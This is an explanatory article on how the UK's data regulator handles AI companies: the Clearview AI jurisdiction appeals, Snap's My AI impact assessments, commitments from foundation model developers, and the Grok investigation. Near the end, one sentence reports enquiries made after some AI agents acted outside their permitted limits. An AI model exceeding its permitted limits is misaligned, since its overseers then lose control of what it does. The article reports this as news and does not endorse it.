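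Clearview's argument from international law also failed, so the ICO won on both grounds. State immunity, which protects governments from other countries' courts, can extend to a private company that acts as a state's agent or exercises its sovereign authority. Clearview said it did neither and stressed its independence from its clients. The judges knew of no case that gave immunity to an independent commercial supplier. Some of the contractors among Clearview's clients might qualify for immunity, but Clearview had to prove that, and its evidence was too vague.

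As Clearview argued, deleting millions of faces would change what foreign police could do with its product. But many ordinary laws affect what a government can buy from private companies, and Proops accepted that foreign states could carry out their functions without Clearview.

### Monitoring without anyone watching

The ICO argued in its third ground that Clearview itself monitors people. Clearview said that monitoring requires someone to watch or analyse, but that its staff could not see the images and its system did not sort them by behaviour.

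The ICO's barrister, Jamie Susskind, compared the database to a security camera in a hotel lobby, arguing that the hotel is monitoring its guests even if nobody ever plays the recording. The judges agreed, because the hotel records them so that someone can watch the footage later if needed. They held that automated collection, sorting and storage can be monitoring if a company does it with a view to possible later profiling, by itself or someone else.

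They also thought sorting by face made the case against Clearview stronger, because anyone who wants to monitor people will file the information by person. The evidence included Clearview's material on one man, which showed him with a child, smoking, holding a large quantity of dollar bills and carrying a handgun, and included police mugshots. Clearview had gathered all this before any client searched for him. The ICO therefore won on this ground as well.

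This definition of monitoring is broad, but it doesn't cover every company that scrapes the web. A company that copies web pages to train a chatbot doesn't usually file them by person for later profiling. The UK GDPR may still apply to it, because the law also covers foreign companies that offer goods or services to people in the UK. The monitoring rule matters most for companies like Clearview that hold data about people in the UK but have no customers there.

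The judges also considered what would follow if they were wrong and only the clients did the monitoring. Clearview argued that the law reaches only the organisation that does the monitoring. It conceded that it would be in "grave difficulty" if "related to" had its ordinary meaning, but said that courts should read laws that reach abroad as narrowly as possible. The judges saw no reason to strain the words, because the legislation expressly applies to companies abroad. EU guidance, which they found helpful though not binding, gives the example of a US company that maintains an app for a Canadian developer. If the developer uses the app to monitor people in the EU, the law covers the US company too. The First-tier Tribunal had pointed out that, without this rule, a company could avoid the law by having someone else do the monitoring.

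The ICO lost on its fourth ground, which was that the First-tier Tribunal should have considered the UK trial of 2019 and 2020 as a basis for jurisdiction. The trial looks like Clearview's most obvious connection with the UK, but the ICO had not made this argument in its 77-page written response to Clearview's case or in its submissions at the hearing. The Upper Tribunal held that ignoring a point the ICO had not pursued was not an error of law.

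### What the courts have not decided

The Upper Tribunal did not decide whether Clearview had to pay, despite headlines such as Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI clarifies GDPR scope*. No UK court or tribunal has ruled on whether Clearview broke data protection law or, if it did, whether £7.5 million is the right fine. The Upper Tribunal sent those questions back to the First-tier Tribunal and told it to proceed on the basis that the ICO had jurisdiction.

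The Upper Tribunal gave Clearview permission to go to the Court of Appeal first on 19 December 2025, according to an update to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026 and had not given judgment by early December.

Clearview is asking the court to find that it does not monitor behaviour, that its processing is not related to its clients' monitoring, and that its work for foreign states is exempt. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, explains how these arguments fit together using written submissions from the charity Privacy International, which says that Clearview claims no exemption for monitoring it does itself. If that is right, Clearview must persuade the court that it does not monitor behaviour and also win at least one of its other two arguments.

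Clearview also says that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). It would be hard to remove every UK resident from a database that doesn't record where people live, and Clearview estimated in 2022 that only 2% of its images had location data. But after a legal settlement in Illinois that year, it blocked images with Illinois location data from searches and stopped creating vectors for images from websites with "Chicago" or "Illinois" in their addresses. It could do something similar for the UK, although this would miss a photograph of a Londoner on an American website.

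### Could the regulator collect the money?

The regulator cannot collect a fine until all appeals have ended, and a company does not normally have to obey an enforcement notice while it appeals. So Clearview has not had to pay or delete anything in the UK in the four and a half years since the ICO acted.

Even if the ICO finally wins, it might not collect the fine. Clearview is incorporated in Delaware and had no corporate presence in the UK when the ICO fined it. The ICO can enforce an unpaid fine through the UK courts, but that helps little if the company has no UK bank account or property. American courts often enforce foreign awards of damages but generally refuse to enforce foreign fines. Other European regulators face the same difficulty. France fined Clearview €20 million in 2022 and added €5.2 million the next year because the company had not complied. When the Dutch regulator fined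 Clearview €30.5 million in 2024, it said it would investigate whether it could hold the company's directors personally responsible.

Proops, for Clearview, told the Upper Tribunal that it is usually futile for Parliament to assert authority over foreigners outside the UK, and that courts should interpret laws accordingly. The judges replied that this law expressly applies abroad. That answers the legal point but does not make the fine easier to collect. A ruling against Clearview would matter more in practice if the company wanted to return to the UK market, and it would help the regulator against other foreign companies with UK offices or assets.

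Enforcement is much simpler against an employer in the UK. In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure and several associated trusts to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scanning to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 sites. The ICO found that Serco had not shown why it needed biometric data when staff could use ID cards or fobs, and had not offered staff a clear alternative. It gave the organisations three months to destroy any biometric data they had no legal duty to keep, but did not fine them. Serco said it would comply.

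## How has the regulator dealt with the companies behind generative AI?

Snap, the American company behind the messaging app Snapchat, has a London office and accepted that UK data protection law covered its chatbot, My AI. The ICO therefore did not have to argue over jurisdiction, as it had with Clearview AI, and could examine whether Snap had complied with the law. The investigation ended in May 2024 without a fine or an order. Since then the regulator has mostly tried to persuade generative AI companies to change, although it is formally investigating the companies behind the chatbot Grok.

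### What My AI did with a message

Snap launched My AI, a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT technology, for paying Snapchat+ subscribers on 27 February 2023 and opened it to all UK users on 19 April. The ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes how the chatbot worked.

Suppose a 15-year-old in Cardiff asks My AI where to buy cheap running shoes. Snap sends OpenAI her question, some of her earlier messages to the chatbot, her age group, her city (if she has shared her location) and Snap's instructions on how My AI should behave. If she told My AI the day before about her panic attacks, OpenAI may receive that message too. Snap checks OpenAI's reply against a list of terms before she sees it. Because she seems to want to buy something, Snap also sends her question and age group to Microsoft, which supplies an advert to go in the answer.

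Many of the chatbot's first users were children. In the seven weeks before it opened to everyone, about 35.5% of its daily users were aged 13 to 17. In April, the month of the wider launch, that age group made up about 13% of its monthly users in the UK.

### Getting hold of the assessments

Snap's first data protection impact assessment (DPIA) for its My AI chatbot is dated 24 February 2023, three days before the launch. In March, Snap asked the ICO for a meeting and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the two did not meet until 20 April, the day after the chatbot became available to all UK users.

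After the meeting, the ICO asked Snap to answer eight questions that it had published for developers and users of generative AI. On 17 May it asked for the DPIA as well. Snap replied that this was a "live document" and that it would rather answer the questions first. Two days later the ICO issued an information notice demanding every version.

Snap sent the current version of its assessment on 26 May and three earlier versions, with parts blacked out, on 31 May. It said the hidden parts were confidential links to internal documents and not relevant. The ICO insisted on full copies and had all four by 5 June, less than three weeks after it first asked. On 23 June it told Snap that it was investigating and issued a second notice, this time for the documents behind the assessments.

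### Four faults and a fifth version

On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued Snap with a preliminary enforcement notice. The ICO proposed to make the company stop using UK users' data for My AI until it had written a new DPIA and the ICO had confirmed in writing that the assessment complied with the law. On 22 November Snap sent a fifth version of the DPIA, which replaced the previous four.

The law requires a DPIA to cover four things, and the ICO's provisional view was that Snap had got all of them wrong.

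Snap first had to describe what it would do with people's data. The early versions did not properly explain how Snap used messages for advertising or how long it kept them. They also did not identify the special category data My AI was likely to handle, although Snap was receiving data about users' ethnicity and sexual orientation. In the fifth version, Snap described step by step how data flowed between itself, OpenAI and Microsoft. It said that it kept text messages until the user deleted them or for the lifetime of the account, and that Microsoft could not use the data to build profiles of My AI users.

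Snap also had to assess whether its use of data was necessary and proportionate. It had compared My AI with a search engine, and the ICO thought it had not considered how a chatbot might change what people disclose. For example, someone who types "running shoes Cardiff" into a search box might tell a chatbot why she stopped running. In the fifth version, Snap considered this and concluded that users were likely to be "more tentative" with My AI. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with a Snap document that called My AI an "AI best friend". The ICO accepted that Snap had now considered the issue, but did not endorse its conclusion.

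The risk assessment in the early versions was a table of one-word ratings with no reasons. It didn't cover the risks of showing adverts to teenagers, of large-scale handling of special category data, or of teenagers failing to understand what happened to their data. The fifth version set out seven general risks. For each, Snap rated the likelihood and severity, listed its safeguards, rated the remaining risk and explained why it had rejected other measures. Snap separately assessed the risks to users aged 13 to 17, using the 15 standards in the ICO's code on children's data. For example, it rated the risk of teenagers seeing unsuitable content, including adverts, as high without safeguards and medium with them.

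The last requirement was to identify safeguards. In the first two versions, Snap described the risks as "compounded" for teenagers but offered them no extra protection. It had also counted an on-screen warning against sharing sensitive information as a safeguard, then moved the warning to a support page without explaining why. The fifth version listed measures specifically for teenagers. Snap assigned each user an age group based on the lower of their stated and inferred ages, and set the chatbot to respond accordingly. Parents could see whether their child was using My AI, and by February 2024 they could turn it off. Snap also revised the on-screen notice in December 2023.

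### A mistake repeated four times

All four early versions of Snap's data protection impact assessment for its My AI chatbot rated the risk to teenagers after safeguards as "high" and marked it "accepted". Article 36 of the UK GDPR requires a company to consult the regulator before processing data at that level of remaining risk, but Snap launched My AI without doing so.

Snap said the rating was a clerical error. A senior executive said in a signed witness statement that Snap had decided, at meetings between 22 and 24 February 2023, that the risk to children was medium. Someone recorded this wrongly in the first version, and the team copied the mistake into the next three without noticing.

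The ICO pointed out that Snap had also called its process "careful, thorough and rigorous", and noted some inconsistency in its account, but accepted the explanation. Since Snap had really thought the risk was medium, it had no duty to consult.

The ICO heard the evidence and may well have been right about what Snap believed. But companies write these assessments so that the regulator can see what they decided before launch, and here the ICO gave more weight to a statement made after the investigation began than to four written records. The records contained no reasons for their ratings, so the ICO could not tell from them whether "medium" was justified.

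### Did the investigation work?

In its decision of 21 May 2024, the ICO found that Snap had complied with the duty to carry out a DPIA "as of 22 November 2023". It made no final finding on whether the first four versions of the DPIA broke the law, though it called their risk assessment "cursory". It also did not decide whether Snap had a lawful basis for using people's data in My AI, whether it kept messages for too long, or whether the chatbot complied with data protection law more generally.

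On one reading, the ICO succeeded. It noticed a weak assessment within months of the launch, threatened to stop the processing, and got a much better assessment with new protections for teenagers. It also published its reasoning at length, so other companies can see how much detail it expects.

On a less generous reading, Snap ran My AI for almost nine months without a proper assessment, while teenagers used it, and paid no penalty. An enforcement notice requires a company to fix a problem, so once Snap had fixed it, the ICO had nothing left to order. A fine would have punished the earlier failure, but the ICO's preliminary notice did not propose one.

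Both readings fit the facts, but the second is more worrying for future cases. The law requires a DPIA before processing starts because that is when a company can most easily change its product or decide not to launch. The Snap case suggests that a company can launch first and write a proper assessment once the regulator objects. The company would have some legal costs and might have to suspend the product, though Snap did not have to.

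### Changes at Meta, LinkedIn and Microsoft

In 2024 the ICO raised concerns with three other large companies without taking formal enforcement action. In June, Meta paused a plan to train its AI on UK users' Facebook and Instagram posts at the ICO's request. Meta resumed the plan in September with a simpler way for users to object, and the ICO stressed that it had not approved the training. LinkedIn suspended similar training the same month. Microsoft changed Recall, a Windows feature that regularly saves images of the user's screen, so that it stayed off unless the user turned it on.

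In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO took credit for changes to generative AI at all three companies. It said the changes improved transparency and security, and stopped some processing until organisations could meet their legal obligations. It didn't say which company had made which changes.

The pauses at Meta and LinkedIn mattered because keeping someone's posts out of a model before training is much easier than removing them afterwards. The ICO's role in the Recall change is harder to judge because security researchers had also heavily criticised the feature. The ICO cited an estimate that 18 million people in the UK use AI and said "these users" would benefit, but not all of them use these companies' products.

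### Supervising eleven developers

In 2025 the ICO set up a programme to supervise foundation model developers. Stan reported that the ICO chose 11 companies based on their risk of breaking the rules, share of the UK market and use of higher-risk training data. This let the regulator examine the companies whose models power many other AI products, without waiting for a complaint about each product.

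On 8 October 2026 the Information Commission named ten companies that had "made, or committed to make" changes: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The eleventh company was Elon Musk's xAI. According to DIGIT's *ICO Secures Better Data Protection from AI Developers* (2026), the changes included clearer information for the public, better ways for people to exercise their rights and tougher assessments of safeguards.

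The phrase "made, or committed to make" covers both completed changes and promises. Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* gives an example of each and points to the ICO's report, *Building trust and transparency into generative AI development*. Anthropic has updated its privacy policy for non-users whose data it may hold. The policy now explains Anthropic's separate purposes for using personal data at different stages of developing a model, as the ICO had been asking developers to do since 2024.

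Apple has promised to update its privacy documents and its written legitimate interests assessment. It will add details of its reasons for processing training data, its safety measures and the filters it uses to exclude some data.

These changes are useful, but a clearer policy does not in itself reduce the amount of personal data that goes into a model. Apple's assessment will help the regulator check the company's reasoning, but the public may never see it because companies do not have to publish these assessments.

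The Information Commission says it is monitoring whether the companies keep their commitments. Neither Stan nor DIGIT reports any deadlines or describes how the regulator will check. It could use its new power to require technical reports, which would give it more information than the companies' own updates. The commitments are also weaker than an enforcement notice, because if Apple missed one, the regulator would still have to show that Apple had broken data protection law before it could issue an order or a fine.

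The regulator has reason to be patient because it accepts that current training practices make compliance difficult. It also expects privacy technology to improve, which could let developers protect people better without making their models less useful. If it does, a safeguard the regulator accepts in 2026 may not be enough a few years later.

Persuasion may also work better than fines with some foreign companies. The ICO has spent more than four years trying to enforce a fine against Clearview AI, and could face similar trouble with DeepSeek, a Chinese company. That argument is weaker for companies such as Google and Microsoft, which have large businesses in the UK.

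### Grok and the AI agents

The regulator has been tougher with xAI. In February 2026 the ICO opened formal investigations into X.AI LLC, which develops the Grok chatbot, and X Internet Unlimited Company, part of the social network X. Poireault reported that the investigations cover how the companies used personal data in connection with Grok, and the chatbot's potential to produce harmful sexualised images and videos.

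A sexualised image of an identifiable woman is her personal data even if it is fake, because it relates to her. If a user makes one from her holiday photograph, the questions for the regulator include whether the companies had a lawful basis for using the photograph, treated her fairly and built in safeguards to prevent this. The harm is much easier to see than the harm from an unclear privacy policy.

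The ICO paused its supervision of xAI after opening the investigation, which was still under way in October 2026. The regulator has not announced any findings.

The Information Commission has also made enquiries with OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, after reports that some AI agents had acted outside their permitted limits. Its other priorities include chatbots that adapt to each user, such as those people use for role-play or companionship. These raise many of the same questions as My AI, since people may tell a companion chatbot things they would not type into a search engine.

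### Persuasion or penalties?

Neither the Snap case nor the supervision programme has led to a fine. When the ICO listed its work on AI in January 2026, it named two examples of enforcement, Clearview AI and Serco Leisure. Both cases were about biometric data rather than generative AI, and neither has brought in any money.

In June 2026, critics also accused the ICO of "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints, and it faced a threat of legal action, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* (2026). The critics called its new system for sorting complaints a "digital bin".

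The criticism was about data protection complaints in general, but it matters for AI too. If a developer promises to respect people's objections and then ignores them, the people who objected are likely to find out first, so a regulator that relies on such promises needs to hear from them. They can also go to court, but few will pay a lawyer to dispute the use of a small amount of their data in a training set.

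The regulator describes its approach as "pragmatic, evidence-based and proportionate". It says it will work with developers that engage constructively, and will intervene when organisations "expose people to avoidable harm" or go ahead without adequate safeguards. ICO's *Objective 1*, an account of its work that covers children's privacy, says the regulator's interventions have led major online platforms to improve their practices, benefiting more than one million children. This is the regulator's own assessment, and it concerns online services for children rather than the training of AI models.

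The case for persuasion is strongest where nobody yet knows how to comply. Fining a developer because it cannot remove one person's data from a trained model would not make removal possible, and the regulator would have to explain why it had not also fined the developer's competitors. But this does not justify leniency over duties companies already know how to meet, such as writing a proper DPIA before launching a chatbot for teenagers.
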